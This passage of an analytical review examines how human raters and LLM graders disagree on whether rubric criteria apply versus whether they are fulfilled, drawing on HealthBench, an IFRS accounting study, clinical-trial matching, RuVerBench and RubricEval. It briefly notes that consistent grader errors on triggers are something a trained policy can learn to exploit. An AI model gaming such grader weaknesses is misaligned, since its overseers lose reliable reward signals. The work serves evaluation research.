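| Scinto, adjusted | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| *Using electronic health records to measure physician performance for acute conditions* | 0.96 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Language research offers a looser parallel. For *Semi-Automatic Acquisition of Domain-Specific Translation Lexicons* (1997), Resnik and Melamed asked six fluent speakers of French and English to judge 400 word pairs that a program had proposed as translations. The annotators rejected pairs that could not help in building a glossary and classified the rest by type. Kappa between each annotator and the group's label ranged from 0.44 to 0.90 (average 0.71) on whether to keep a pair, and from 0.55 to 0.74 (average 0.67) on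 its type. Four of the six annotators had a higher kappa on the first question. The group's label included each annotator's own vote, which inflates all the kappa values.

These results may not carry over to criteria for AI responses. The nurses in the American and Australian studies trained for days or weeks, and the Australian team gave its nurses a manual with definitions and eligibility rules. People who label chatbot conversations with only the criterion's text would probably agree less on both questions, and the medical data don't show on which question agreement would drop more.

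### Agreement on the exact clauses

The document-currency study by Shah and colleagues appears to show a much larger gap. Its main experiment uses technical standards, but a supplement describes a case study on India's rules for rooftop solar power. Each case is an invented application with an electricity bill, an installer's proposal and a record from the power company. Two of the authors, neither of them a legal professional, separately labeled the same 20 cases. They recorded whether to approve the application, at what stage any obstacle arose, and which clauses decided the outcome.

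Their decisions matched 80% of the time (kappa 0.60), and they placed the obstacle at the same stage 85% of the time (kappa 0.79). They listed exactly the same deciding clauses in only 3 of the 20 cases (15%, kappa 0.14). These results might seem to show good agreement on outcomes and almost none on which rules apply.

However, matching an exact set is a much stricter test than matching a yes-or-no decision. If two annotators choose the same four clauses and one adds a fifth, they count as disagreeing completely. Suppose ten clauses could plausibly matter in each case, and the annotators agree on each clause 83% of the time, independently of the others. They would then choose identical sets in about 15% of cases (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.15), even though they agreed slightly more often on each clause than on the decision. The real number of plausible clauses is unknown, so this is only an illustration,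 but 15% agreement on exact sets is compatible with quite good agreement on individual clauses.

Shah and colleagues give two further reasons for the low figure. Some answers differed only in notation, such as "cl-4.2" and "cl-4(2)", and in other cases several sets of clauses supported the same outcome. The clauses that decide an outcome may also be only some of those that apply. If an application falls under six clauses and fails because of one, an annotator who lists only that one is not denying that the other five apply.

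The audit is more informative about the answer key, which the team built with AI help. After a third author settled the annotators' disagreements, the key's outcome differed from the human label in 18 of 60 cases. In the differing cases that the researchers inspected, the annotators had relied on a second clause that the key's rule did not check. In one, the key listed an application as approved because it met a limit on transformer capacity, while the annotators rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation. A grader that applied the missing clause could therefore be marked wrong against this key. In 36 of the other 42 cases, the outcomes matched but the deciding clauses differed. Shah and colleagues treat the case study as descriptive and base none of their main findings on it.

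### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to health questions, provides far more data, but its labels do not separate the two questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether one response met one criterion. The judgments cover 34 criteria and 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

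The researchers used a statistical model to divide the variation in the labels among its possible sources. Differences between physicians, some of whom are stricter than others, accounted for 2.4%. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because responses meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Differences between criteria explained even less of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, between 3.6% and 6.9% depending on the method. Rewriting a few bad criteria would therefore not remove most of the disagreement. Because no physician judged the same case twice, the researchers could not tell how much of the remainder came from individual physicians being inconsistent.

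The kind of uncertainty in a conversation did make a clear difference. Physicians had tagged some of the prompts for this in a separate process, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | reference |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

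The odds ratio compares the odds of disagreement with the odds for prompts with no uncertainty. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds, while open medical questions had no detectable effect. A second set of tags gave a similar result. The disagreement rate was 35.3% when the prompt lacked enough context and 25.8% when it had enough.

This fits the idea that people disagree about triggers when a conversation leaves out the deciding fact. If a criterion applies to pregnant patients and the user never mentions pregnancy, one physician may apply it and another may not. But physicians can also disagree about fulfillment when context is missing, for instance about whether a dose is right for a patient whose weight is unknown. The tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The quality of the response, estimated from the other labels, explains 3.0%, and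 physicians disagree most often on borderline answers.

The labels don't allow a finer analysis, because a physician who thinks a criterion does not apply still has to choose "met" or "not met". A disagreement about whether the criterion applies may therefore look like a disagreement about the response, or may not show up at all. Some projects' instructions specify which label to use when a criterion does not apply. In *SCRIBE* (2025), a study of models that answer students' questions, the annotators agreed to mark a response as actionable if the question called for no action. If two annotators disagree about whether a question calls for action and the response gives clear steps, both record "yes" and the labels don't show their disagreement. If the response gives generic advice, the annotator who thinks no action is called for records "yes" and the other records "no", so their disagreement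 about the question looks like one about the advice.

### Why people might disagree about triggers

Missing facts are the best-supported explanation for disagreement. Besides the HealthBench result, Resnik and Melamed ran a pilot in which one annotator judged word pairs first without context and then with sentences showing how the words were used. The annotator accepted 57.75% of the pairs as valid without context and 69.5% with it. Only one person took part, but the word pairs were the same both times, so the added context probably accounts for most of the difference. For a criterion about minors, the missing context might be an earlier message that the rater never received. Two raters who make different assumptions about missing context will disagree even if they understand the criterion in the same way.

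Vague scope words could also divide raters. With "if the user is vulnerable", for example, each rater has to decide who counts as vulnerable. However, the clearest evidence that vague wording lowers agreement is about a requirement, not a trigger. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators checked images of a Kasavu saree against the criterion that it must not have "heavy embellishment". Their agreement was 0.58, because they had to decide for themselves what counted as heavy. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with more evaluative language, but this language and the length of the texts together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Vagueness would lower agreement on applicability more than on fulfillment only if triggers tended to be vaguer than requirements, which these studies did not test.

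Raters may also disagree about whether implied information satisfies a condition. Two people can notice that a user mentioned tenth-grade homework, infer that the user is probably 15 or 16, and still disagree about whether this satisfies "if the user says they are under 18". More context would not settle their dispute, because they already agree on the facts. In a related problem, the rooftop-solar key's rule functions and the annotators differed on which regulations applied to a case. This explanation is the most specific to applicability but has the least measurement behind it. To test it directly, researchers could ask raters separately what they believe about the user and whether the criterion applies given that belief.

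### How rare triggers lower kappa

How much a rare trigger lowers kappa can be calculated. If two raters each answer "applies" in a share p of cases and disagree in a share d, the formula for kappa reduces to

κ = 1 − d / [2p(1 − p)]

The denominator is the disagreement expected by chance. It is largest when the criterion applies in half the cases and shrinks as that share falls, so each disagreement then lowers the agreement score more.

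| Share of "applies" verdicts | Kappa at 90% raw agreement | Kappa at 98% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.79 |

Real data show the same pattern. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* compares assessments by research nurses with those by the homes' own nurses. They agreed 89.1% of the time on urinary tract infections and 91.4% on incontinence. Despite this similar agreement, kappa was 0.45 for infections, which affected about 8% of residents, and 0.78 for incontinence, which affected 62%. Kappa can still be high for a rare item. Tube feeding was as rare as urinary infection, but the nurses agreed on it 98.1% of the time and kappa was 0.83.

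This effect could account for the whole gap in the American study. Patients there received 54.9% of recommended care, which is close to the even split at which kappa is highest for a given raw agreement. If raw agreement were 90% on both questions and reviewers found patients eligible in about 29% of the decisions, kappa would be 0.80 for scoring and 0.76 for eligibility. This calculation is rough because McGlynn and colleagues averaged kappa over many indicators, but it shows that a difference of 0.04 means little without the raw agreement.

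Kappa for fulfillment can fall in the same way, as it did in Autorubric's chemistry exams. In *VABench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial skills in AI models, three annotators all agreed on one criterion in 97.41% of episodes, but kappa was only 0.723 because almost every episode met it. In an extreme case, Resnik and Melamed's filters had left mostly technical terms, so nearly every pair belonged in a technical glossary, and two annotators had a kappa of 0.00 on that question despite high raw agreement.

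Researchers call this the "kappa paradox". One common remedy, used in *Agreement between parent reported and clinical coding of asthma*, is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, which for a yes-or-no question equals twice the raw agreement minus one. At 90% agreement it is 0.80, no matter how rare the trigger is. But it can be misleadingly high when raters miss rare triggers, since two people who always answer "does not apply" score a perfect 1.

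Measuring agreement separately for each answer is more informative. In the earlier example of 100 conversations, the two raters gave 20 "applies" verdicts between them, and the other rater agreed with 10 of these, or 50%. For "does not apply", the other rater agreed with 170 of 180 verdicts, or 94%. The raters agreed much more often on who was an adult than on who was a minor, which neither the raw agreement of 90% nor the kappa of 0.44 shows directly.

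### How disputed cases drop out

Fulfillment agreement can also look better than it is because of which cases researchers include. *Selecting process quality indicators for the integrated care of vulnerable older adults* computed agreement on whether care met an indicator only for cases where both nurses considered the indicator applicable. This rule is sensible because a nurse who thinks an indicator does not apply has no fulfillment verdict to compare. But it excludes every case where the nurses disagreed about applicability, and the facts that made applicability hard to judge may also make fulfillment hard to judge.

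Suppose a criterion applies in 80 cases. Two raters both recognize this in 60 and agree on fulfillment in 54 of them, so the reported agreement is 90%. The other 20 are left out because one rater answered "not applicable". If both had judged fulfillment in those cases and agreed in only 12, their agreement over all 80 would have been 82.5% (66 out of 80), which is 7.5 points lower than the reported figure. If the disputed cases were no harder than the others, excluding them would make no difference on average. Researchers can check whether they are harder by asking both raters to judge fulfillment in them as if the criterion applied.

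The size of this effect depends on how many cases drop out. In the pneumonia study, the reviewers disagreed about only 12 of the 210 visits that at least one of them counted, so excluding those 12 could hardly have changed the results for the measures of care. The effect could be large in a study with many disputed triggers.

The choice of cases can also inflate agreement on applicability. Wiles and colleagues had 132,268 possible combinations of child and indicator in their review of real records, and software ruled out 94.9% of them because the child was the wrong age. The nurses judged the remaining 6,707 and marked 13% of those as not applicable. If the researchers had counted the software's exclusions as cases where two nurses agreed, raw agreement on applicability would have been at least 94.9%, even if the nurses had disagreed about every case they read.

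## Graders compared with reference labels

A test can measure over-application and under-application separately only if its reference labels include "not applicable" and it records which wrong verdict the grader gave. Few published tests meet both conditions. In the largest of these, on accounting rules, most of the graders' errors are about applicability, while in a smaller one on clinical trials, only about a sixth are. Most other tests allow only two verdicts, so they mix applicability errors with fulfillment errors.

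### Three graders and the accounting rules

Akasukpe and colleagues took 4,000 passages, each a paragraph from company accounts, and used a search program to pair each one with the five rules closest in meaning, each a paragraph of the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded every pair as "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". A rule is "not applicable" if it does not cover the passage's topic, as when a rule about leases is paired with a passage about revenue. "Not complied" means that the rule covers the topic but the passage alone does not satisfy it, even if another page of the accounts does.

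The three graders agreed on 11,161 pairs. Human analysts, who could not see the graders' verdicts, labeled the pairs on which the graders disagreed. Two pairs remained unresolved, which left 8,837 human labels and 19,998 pairs in total.

The researchers compared each grader with the majority vote of the three. Each row below covers the pairs that the majority placed in one class and shows how the grader's verdicts on those pairs were distributed.

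| Grader | Majority verdict | "Complied" | "Not complied" | "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Complied | 83.7% | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| | Not complied | 0.8% | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| | N/A | 0.1% | 47.2% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Complied | 88.4% | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| | Not complied | 1.1% | 89.7% | 9.2% |
| | N/A | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 92.5% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| | Not complied | 4.7% | 70.3% | 25.0% |
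| | N/A | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

Measured this way, the graders err about applicability in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 over-applied criteria, labeling 47% of the N/A pairs "not complied". Gemini and Claude under-applied them, labeling 25% and 9% of the "not complied" pairs N/A, respectively.

The percentages alone do not show how much of each grader's error concerns applicability, because the three classes differ in size. By majority vote, 11,759 pairs were N/A, 7,369 were not complied and 872 were complied. Multiplying each percentage by the count for its class gives the approximate number of errors of each kind. For example, 47.2% of 11,759 is about 5,550.

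| Error, judged by the majority vote | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-application | 5,562 | 71 | 59 |
| Under-application | 29 | 680 | 1,856 |
| False pass | 59 | 81 | 346 |
| False fail | 128 | 99 | 52 |
| **Share about applicability** | **97%** | **81%** | **83%** |

This split is calculated from tables published by Akasukpe and colleagues, who do not report it themselves. The counts are slightly too high. They add up to about 9,020 departures from the majority, but the maximum possible given the study's totals is 8,883.

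A more serious problem is that each grader casts one of the three votes. If two graders make the same mistake, their mistake becomes the majority label, and the third grader's correct verdict is counted as an error. The human labels show that this happened often. On the split pairs, analysts confirmed 85% of the majority's N/A verdicts but only 23% of its "not complied" verdicts. The over-application charged to GPT-4.1 therefore mostly stands, but much of the under-application charged to the other two does not. The majority called 2,986 of the split pairs "not complied", and the published figures imply that analysts labeled about 1,800 of these N/A. The dissenting grader answered "complied" in fewer than 500 of the 2,986 pairs and N/A in the rest, so at least about half of the dissenting N/A verdicts matched the human label.

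### The same graders against human labels

Of the 8,837 split pairs, the analysts labeled 6,529 N/A, 1,394 "not complied" and 914 "complied". Akasukpe and colleagues do not publish full tables comparing verdicts with these labels, but they give enough figures to separate the two kinds of error. Claude, for instance, recognized 82% of the N/A pairs, or about 5,350. Its N/A answers were right 83% of the time, so it must have answered N/A about 6,450 times, about 1,100 of them wrongly. The number of fulfillment errors can then be calculated from its overall accuracy.

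| Error, judged by human labels | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-application | 6,400 | 1,180 | 650 |
| Under-application | 30 | 1,100 | 1,470 |
| False pass or false fail | 790 | 630 | 200 |
| **Share about applicability** | **89%** | **78%** | **91%** |

Applicability errors still outnumber fulfillment errors for all three graders, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini still tend to err in opposite directions on applicability. Claude no longer tends toward either direction. It has over a thousand over-applications when compared with the analysts' labels, up from almost none when compared with the vote. Many of these are presumably on pairs where Claude and GPT-4.1 had outvoted Gemini.

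These counts exclude the pairs on which the graders agreed. If the graders were right about all of those pairs, rules truly applied in 36% of the full dataset, and the error rates in the reward model's terms are as follows.

| Rate over all pairs | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-application rate o | 50% | 9% | 5% |
| Under-application rate u | 0.5% | 15% | 20% |
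| Correct "applies" verdicts | 53% | 84% | 90% |

GPT-4.1 would be by far the worst of the three as a source of training rewards, since nearly half of the pairs it treated as binding were not. Gemini would miss a fifth of the binding rules but would seldom reward a policy for following a rule that did not apply.

The assumption behind these rates is untested, because no person checked the unanimous pairs. A classifier trained on the human labels matched only 66% of the unanimous verdicts. The graders may often have agreed on a wrong answer, or the classifier may have done badly on unanimous pairs because it was trained only on disputed ones.

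The human labels are uncertain too. Three junior analysts each labeled a separate portion of the split pairs, so most labels rest on one person's judgment. On the 161 pairs that all three labeled, they were unanimous on 81, split two to one on 75 and gave three different answers on 5, for a multi-rater kappa of 0.39. This overlap set was unusually hard because it included all 44 pairs on which the graders had given three different verdicts. Those pairs made up 27% of the overlap set but only 0.5% of all pairs sent to analysts, so the analysts would probably agree more often on the rest. Even so, errors in single labels could account for some of the under-application and over-application in the table, particularly for Claude, whose two counts are close.

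### Why GPT-4.1 almost never answered "not applicable"

On the human-labeled pairs, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time. The prompt may partly explain this. It instructed graders to judge only the passage provided, to treat any missing disclosure as non-compliance, and to answer "not applicable" if the requirement was not relevant to the passage. When a passage about revenue is paired with a rule about leases, the last two instructions both seem to apply, because the lease information is missing and the rule is irrelevant. GPT-4.1 seems to have followed the instruction about missing disclosures, and the other two models the one about relevance. All three models received the same prompt, so it cannot explain why they differed. A prompt that instructed graders to decide relevance first might have considerably reduced GPT-4.1's over-application, but the study did not test other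 wordings.

The choice of pairs also made over-application easy. Because the search program retrieved the rules closest to each passage, most of the N/A rules covered topics related to the passage. With randomly chosen rules, all three graders would probably have recognized more of the N/A pairs. People who write a rubric for one prompt rarely include many criteria that do not apply to it. This dataset most closely resembles a long fixed rulebook that a grader checks against every response.

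"Applicable" also has a narrower meaning here than in many conditional criteria. The graders had to decide whether a rule and a passage shared a topic. They did not have to find a fact such as the user's age several messages back, or decide whether "tenth-grade homework" satisfies a condition about being under 18. A grader could be good at matching topics and bad at these other tasks, or the reverse.

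The shares of 97%, 81% and 83% also depend on the mix of classes. Only 4.4% of the pairs were "complied" by majority vote, so the graders had few chances to fail a passage that satisfied its rule. If the three classes had been equally common and each grader's percentages in every row had stayed the same, applicability errors would have made up 76% of GPT-4.1's errors, 72% of Gemini's and 44% of Claude's. Applicability errors therefore dominated Claude's errors in the first calculation as much because of the data as because of the grader.

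Gemini was the most accurate of the three models on the human-labeled pairs, at 73.7%, but a program that always answered N/A would have scored 73.9%. Accuracy figures can therefore be misleading. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Combining the graders

A simple majority vote was 64.1% accurate on the human-labeled pairs, less accurate than Claude (67.2%) or Gemini alone, even though the graders erred in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 voted "not complied" on nearly every pair, so when one other grader wrongly voted the same way, the majority was wrong too.

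The graders' confidence scores were little help in catching errors. GPT-4.1's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 81 percentage points on average. One method that weighed each model's votes together with a classifier's predictions reached 79.1% accuracy, but it did so by almost never giving the "not complied" verdict. It ranked above Gemini on accuracy even though it found practically no violations.

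A classifier trained on human labels performed best. It took the rule, the passage and the three graders' scores as input, and reached 82.4% accuracy and a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.28 for Gemini. "Not complied" remained its weakest class, although "complied" was rarer. This suggests that it is hard to recognize when a rule applies but is not satisfied, even after training on the graders' biases.

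### Patients and clinical trials

The clinical-trial data used by He and colleagues also include an N/A label, and the results look very different. In 36 of the 774 cases, the condition did not apply. When JEV and Qwen Flash assessed all of a patient's conditions for a trial together, each recognized 11 of those 36 cases (about 31%). Qwen called most of the other 25 "not met", while JEV divided them between "not met" and "insufficient information". Both models gave an N/A verdict on only 1% to 2% of the cases where the condition did apply or the record had too little information to decide.

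The over-application rate of 69% is higher than GPT-4.1's on the accounting rules, though with only 36 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 82%. These errors barely affect the overall score because so few conditions were inapplicable. The published percentages imply that about a sixth of each model's mistakes were applicability errors and about three-quarters were confusions between a definite answer and missing information. A grader's share of applicability errors is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges applicability unless the frequency of N/A cases is known.

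Some of the 69% may reflect a labeling convention. In one case, a trial excluded patients on reproductive grounds and the patient was an older adult. The reference label was N/A, but both models answered "not met", meaning the patient did not have the excluded condition. That answer is literally true and leads to the same enrollment decision. He and colleagues therefore treat the case as a disagreement about labels rather than proof of a harmful mistake. The prompt also told the models to reserve N/A for "genuine non-applicability", which may have discouraged them from using it.

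The data come from an earlier project that produced much better figures. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2023) tested TrialGPT, a system built on GPT-4, and reported an accuracy of 0.98 for exclusion criteria labeled "not applicable" and 0.859 for exclusion criteria overall. Despite the 0.98 figure, the system still tended to confuse "not excluded", "no relevant information" and "not applicable". The two studies also differ in their models, prompts and selection of cases, so the gap between 0.98 and 31% cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

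### What happens when only two verdicts are allowed

Most benchmarks for graders record only whether a response satisfies a criterion. Suppose such a benchmark labels 100 criteria "satisfied", but 30 of these have triggers that never occurred. One grader wrongly applies 12 of the 30 and fails them. Another judges every trigger correctly but wrongly fails 12 of the 70 criteria that did apply. Both have a false-fail rate of 12%, although the first makes only applicability errors and the second only fulfillment errors.

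Under-application is even harder to detect. A grader that misses a criterion's trigger will usually pass the criterion. The benchmark then records a false pass if the response violated the criterion and a correct verdict if the response complied.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found signs of this problem in RuVerBench, one of the most carefully labeled benchmarks of its kind. It contains 2,458 criteria applied to long research reports and to the logs of AI coding agents. Two groups of annotators labeled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers then rechecked every disagreement.

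The best of 18 graders did about as well as the annotators on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on violated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7 on research reports, where the two groups of annotators averaged 94.5 against the final labels. GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on coding logs, where the annotators averaged 90.5.

Peng and colleagues then read the explanations that the leading graders gave for their wrong verdicts. Some graders accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and others added demands that were not in the criterion. GPT-5.4, the best grader on the coding-log half of the benchmark, often treated optional or untriggered conditions there as requirements. These verdicts are over-applications, a kind of applicability error, but the score does not distinguish them from other false fails.

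In a contrasting example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded a criterion that required the coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent had just created a file and edited it without first reading it. Gemini passed the criterion because the agent already knew the contents, in effect making an exception that the rule did not contain. The benchmark lists the case as a false pass, but it can also be understood as under-application.

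Nobody can say how common such cases are in RuVerBench, because its labels do not mark untriggered criteria. The right label for these criteria is also unclear. The annotators' instructions required positive evidence that a criterion was satisfied and warned against passing a response merely because no violation was visible. Read literally, the instructions make an untriggered criterion "not satisfied". The graders' prompt for coding logs, however, called for a "fail" only if the agent broke the requirement or ignored it "when it should apply". Since Peng and colleagues count GPT-5.4's verdicts on untriggered conditions as errors, the annotators must have marked at least some of these criteria as satisfied. They may have marked others as not satisfied. Peng and colleagues also removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, which probably excluded some of the hardest triggers.

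In the study, a grader's strictness varied with the kind of text. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs but lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on the logs and strict about facts and formatting in the reports. An over-application rate measured on one kind of text may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another. The leading graders also failed on mostly different items. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap between two graders' errors averaged 16% on reports and 21% on logs.

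Repeated grading helps only with errors that vary from run to run. GPT-OSS-120B graded a sample of the coding criteria nine times and gave the wrong verdict more often than the right one on 19.8% of them. A majority vote over its own answers would return the wrong verdict on those criteria. Any of these errors that come from misread triggers are the consistent kind of applicability error that a policy can learn to exploit.

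### Conditional criteria in RubricEval

If graders found triggers especially difficult, they should be less accurate on criteria that contain a condition. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test. Its benchmark has 3,486 criteria for judging whether chatbots followed instructions, sorted into 13 types. One type, "conditional logic", covers criteria that require a response to change depending on a condition or context. One example is whether the response included a specified error message if it could not answer the query.

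| Grader | Accuracy, conditional logic | Accuracy, all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 71.2% |
| o3-mini | 80.9% | 81.4% |

The differences are small and go in both directions, so these graders were no worse on conditional criteria. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a condition makes a criterion much harder to grade. The benchmark contains only criteria on which graders initially disagreed, so the easy ones of every type are missing. Passing an untriggered criterion may also count as correct, in which case a lenient grader would score well without checking any triggers. Pan and colleagues do not separate false passes from false fails in these results.

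RubricEval's reference labels have a similar weakness to the accounting study's majority vote, because models produced them. Four models graded each criterion, and if they still disagreed after a second look, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their arguments and decided. The researchers kept only the cases on which these two agreed. People checked 160 of the final labels and agreed with 85% of them. On the harder part of the benchmark, o3 had the highest balanced accuracy of the graders tested, 84.8%, but it had helped set the labels. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose disagreements had put the cases into that part, scored 63.1% and 55.7%. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how the researchers built the benchmark.

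Two other findings depend less on those labels. Pan and colleagues had three graders score the same responses on a separate benchmark. When each grader judged all the criteria at once without giving reasons, the average share of requirements it marked as satisfied ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the graders took one criterion at a time and gave reasons first, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. Peng and colleagues found that putting four or five criteria into one request lowered every tested grader's score on coding logs, often by more than ten points. Neither group checked whether the extra errors involved triggers or fulfillment.

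### Graders stricter than experts

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring fulfillment errors alone. It evaluates AI-written research plans using ten criteria for each research goal, derived from a published paper for that goal. The criteria require features that any valid plan must have, so in principle every criterion applies and there are no triggers to misjudge. Three machine-learning experts assessed the plans for each of 100 goals, and three language models graded the same plans.

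The table compares each grader with the majority of the experts. The ranges cover plans from a model before and after training.

| Grader | Passed when experts said "satisfied" | Failed when experts said "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 22–29% | 95–98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31–34% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% |

If the experts were right, the graders almost never passed a violated criterion but failed between half and three-quarters of the satisfied ones. In the reward model, these errors multiply the incentive to comply by 1 − f₁ − f₂, which here lies between 0.20 and 0.40. A reward from these graders would still favor plans that meet the criteria, but much more weakly than it should.

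However, the experts and the graders applied somewhat different standards. Goel and colleagues found that the experts were generally lenient and passed a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The graders had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including whether it was specific, well justified and efficient, and they had to fail the criterion if that part violated any guideline. Many of the apparent false fails may therefore be cases in which the plan addressed the criterion but broke a guideline.

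The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so a sound plan might reasonably omit the features covered by the other 16%. With no N/A verdict available, a plan that omitted one of these optional features could only pass or fail.

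## Controlled experiments on triggers and violations

Researchers can avoid some problems with reference labels by constructing the test cases themselves. If they write a violation into a dialogue, or change the one sentence that decides whether a criterion applies, they know how the verdict should change without asking anyone to label the case. In the largest experiment of this kind, a strong grader missed violations mostly because it judged replies against the wrong rule. The results of other experiments differ on how much a condition by itself makes grading harder.

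### Planted violations in service dialogues

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark from 318 simulated conversations between customers and the contact-center agents of airlines, insurers and healthcare companies. Each agent follows a rulebook of guidelines. Some hold throughout the conversation, some are steps in a workflow such as booking a flight, and some apply only when a condition occurs. To plant violations, the researchers rewrote 30% of the workflow steps to contradict the originals, and in about half the conversations they also rewrote one conditional guideline. A simulated agent then followed the altered rulebook. The program records which guideline produced each reply, so it can identify the replies that break the original rules. The conversations average 3.7 violations each.

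The grader receives the dialogue and the original rulebook. It names the guideline that governs each of the agent's replies and decides whether the reply violated that guideline. The ranges below cover the three industries.

| Grader | Compliant turns: right guideline and "no violation" | Violating turns: violation flagged | Dialogues with every turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
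| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44–49% | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

GPT-5 usually names the right guideline on compliant turns but misses about a fifth of the violations. These results seem to contradict the common claim that applicability is the harder question, although neither score measures one question alone. A compliant turn requires both the right guideline and the right verdict, while any flag counts on a violating turn.

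A grader that flagged every reply would therefore score 100% on violating turns and 0% on compliant ones. One small reward model in the study came close, flagging 96% of the violations in the healthcare dialogues but clearing only 14% of the compliant replies. The gap between the two scores partly reflects how readily a grader reports violations, and its direction varies by grader. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both score higher on violating turns than on compliant ones in all three industries.

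The two kinds of turn also differ in difficulty by design. The researchers kept a rewritten guideline only if one language model confirmed that the agent's behavior had changed and another failed to notice the violation, which selected for violations that models overlook. A compliant reply entered the dialogue only if a majority of several models agreed that it followed its guideline, so a grader should find these replies easy to recognize as compliant.

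The filter for violations may also have kept some mislabeled replies. If a rewritten guideline produced a different but still acceptable reply, the model checking for violations would correctly find none, and the reply would enter the benchmark as a violation. A human expert agreed with that model's verdicts on 84 of 100 sampled cases, but Yang and colleagues do not report agreement separately for the violations they kept.

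### Judging a reply against the wrong guideline

The manual review of GPT-5's errors is more useful than the scores for separating the two questions. Yang and colleagues sorted 208 errors on compliant turns and 256 on violating turns by cause. The most common cause was choosing the wrong guideline or workflow step, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns and 70% of those on violating turns.

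The 57% partly reflects the scoring rule, which requires the model to cite the right guideline even when a turn is compliant. In one dialogue, the agent transferred a customer to a human and then said goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but it cited the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls. The benchmark counts this as an error, although a training reward based only on the verdict would have been correct.

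The 70% figure is stronger evidence because GPT-5 lost credit on violating turns only when it missed the violation. The reviewers found that the faulty reply often resembled a different step of the workflow, so GPT-5 judged it against that step and found no violation. It therefore under-applied the guideline the reply had broken.

If the reviewed errors are typical, multiplying their shares by GPT-5's miss rates gives a rough estimate of each cause's contribution.

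| Industry | Violations missed | Because of the wrong guideline | For other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 22% | 15% | 7% |
| Insurance | 16% | 14% | 2% |
| Airline | 19% | 10% | 9% |

Most of the other misses were fulfillment errors, in which GPT-5 accepted behavior that resembled the required action or didn't notice that the action was missing. For instance, an airline guideline required the agent to transfer callers with damaged wheelchairs to a human or to "a claims workflow". The agent recorded the claim itself, and GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow. The benchmark counts the verdict as a false pass, though GPT-5's reading is understandable given the guideline's wording.

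The review categories do not match applicability and fulfillment exactly. Losing track of the current workflow step is broader than misreading a trigger, so the 70% may overstate the problem with conditions. But the reviewers put some applicability errors in other categories. For example, one customer asked how to correct a mistake in an electronic signature, and GPT-5 failed the reply for leaving out five steps that deal with access problems. The reviewers classified this as ignored evidence, but GPT-5 had applied a troubleshooting guideline that did not cover the question.

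In another example, the grader, GPT-5, had no N/A option. A customer asked how to reach emergency services in case of a future problem, and the agent gave the number of a crisis line. The rulebook required this information if a customer expressed an intent to self-harm. GPT-5 noted that the customer had expressed no such intent and concluded that the agent had violated the guideline, reading "if" as "only if". Had N/A been available, the same observation would have supported the right verdict. The benchmark's label is also odd, because it names the self-harm guideline as the one governing the reply even though that guideline's trigger was absent.

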